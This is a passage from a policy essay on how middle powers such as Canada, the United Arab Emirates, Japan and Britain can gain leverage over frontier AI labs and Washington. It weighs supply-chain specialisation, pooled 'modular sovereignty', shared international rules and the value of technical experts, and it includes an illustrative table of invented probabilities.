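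**Selective capability.** Chatham House suggests four ways to gain more control: specialising in part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries and hedging between suppliers. Its full paper argues that working on selected parts of frontier AI helps a state understand new systems and anticipate disruption. Talent matters most in this strategy. However, it is hard to choose a speciality that others need. Leicht told Reed to look for what stays scarce when AI is abundant, such as facilities to test and manufacture AI-designed drugs. He also expects the United States to try to build such things at home, so a speciality may not last.

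Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries pool what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing, and keep control of how they use the results. It thinks the best opportunity is in AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Its example is Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and industry. Japan has the engineers and the factory data, but Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the US government could still interrupt the project.

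Pooling increases L in the formula, because a supplier that loses one member's business might lose everyone's. It also invites American pressure. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the US-led partnership on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. The draft would bar members from joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. It was apparently aimed most immediately at a rival Chinese organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether it would be sent. Brookings worries that the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers.

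**Shared rules.** On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for Britain to pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to his office's text of the speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter reported that he wants international principles to come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September.

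Shared rules are attractive because they reduce C. A lab that does extra safety checks alone falls behind its rivals, but it loses much less if they have to do the same. The heads of several labs have made this argument when calling for a coordinated slowdown. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, which rejected international controls at the UN in September. Washington could refuse to sign, as it and Britain did with the 2025 Paris AI summit declaration, or accept only wording that places no obligations on its companies.

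Independent checks would give Britain's testers a natural role in the compact, and their findings can help determine which incidents companies must report. But by putting principles before a domestic law, Burnham is giving up the threat that Solomon used against OpenAI.

### Do experts multiply leverage?

The case for experts is that they help a country get more out of whatever leverage it has. They can identify a demand that matters a great deal but is easy for the lab to meet, which lowers C, and they can check that the lab did what it promised. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could work.

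| | Chance the lab agrees | Chance it keeps the promise | Chance of a real change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Experts only | 4% | 90% | 3.6% |
| Leverage only | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Both | 60% | 90% | 54% |

On these assumptions, experts add 42 percentage points for a country with leverage and only three for a country without it. This difference depends on labs sometimes failing to keep promises that nobody checks, and on whether someone in government can tell when that happens. The dispute over whether Altman had agreed to review old cases suggests that both are realistic concerns.

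The opposing view is that trade, hardware and alliances settle the outcome before any expert is involved. Canada's digital tax failed for reasons other than its drafting. Dutch engineering skill has not given the Dutch government a reason to confront the United States, and Britain's testers lost early access to a model even though their work was, if anything, improving.

Most of the evidence suggests that having experts does little to make a lab or government give way, but does make the concession worth more. The experts who matter are often not AI researchers. Privacy lawyers wrote Italy's demands to OpenAI, and Australia's weak point was the handling of a security email. A government probably needs between a few dozen and a hundred technical people to bargain well, provided they work for the state or will advise it when asked. That is a good reason to fund a testing institute, but not to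 fund several hundred more doctorates.

### Canada and the United Arab Emirates

Canada and the Emirates have nearly opposite strengths. A 2024 ranking of national AI capacity, reproduced by Chatham House, puts Canada eighth and the Emirates 20th, and the Emirates had to import most of its researchers. But the Emirates has cheap electricity, plenty of land and ample state money, and it has promised to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. Canada also has hydropower and minerals, but Ontario's surcharge shows the risk of using them against the country's largest customer.

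In 2025 the Emirates secured OpenAI's first data-centre project outside the United States, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. That November the US government approved the export of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, to the Abu Dhabi company G42. This was a change in American policy, since the previous administration had planned to cap such exports, but the Trump administration had dropped the cap for other countries too. In return, the Emirates aligned themselves more closely with the United States and promised to finance data centres there at least as large as their own.

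Canada got OpenAI to change its rules on police referrals, mainly because of Canada's market and the threat of a law. It also got access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but nothing in Anthropic's selection criteria suggests that Canadian researchers were the reason.

The Emirates therefore got more out of the US government, but its deal covers where the computers are located and who may use them. OpenAI has not publicly agreed to train or release its models differently in exchange for the site. The Emirates also competes with Saudi Arabia, which can offer much the same energy and money, and Washington can stop approving chip exports whenever it likes. The concession Canada won was much smaller, but it changed how a frontier lab treats dangerous users.
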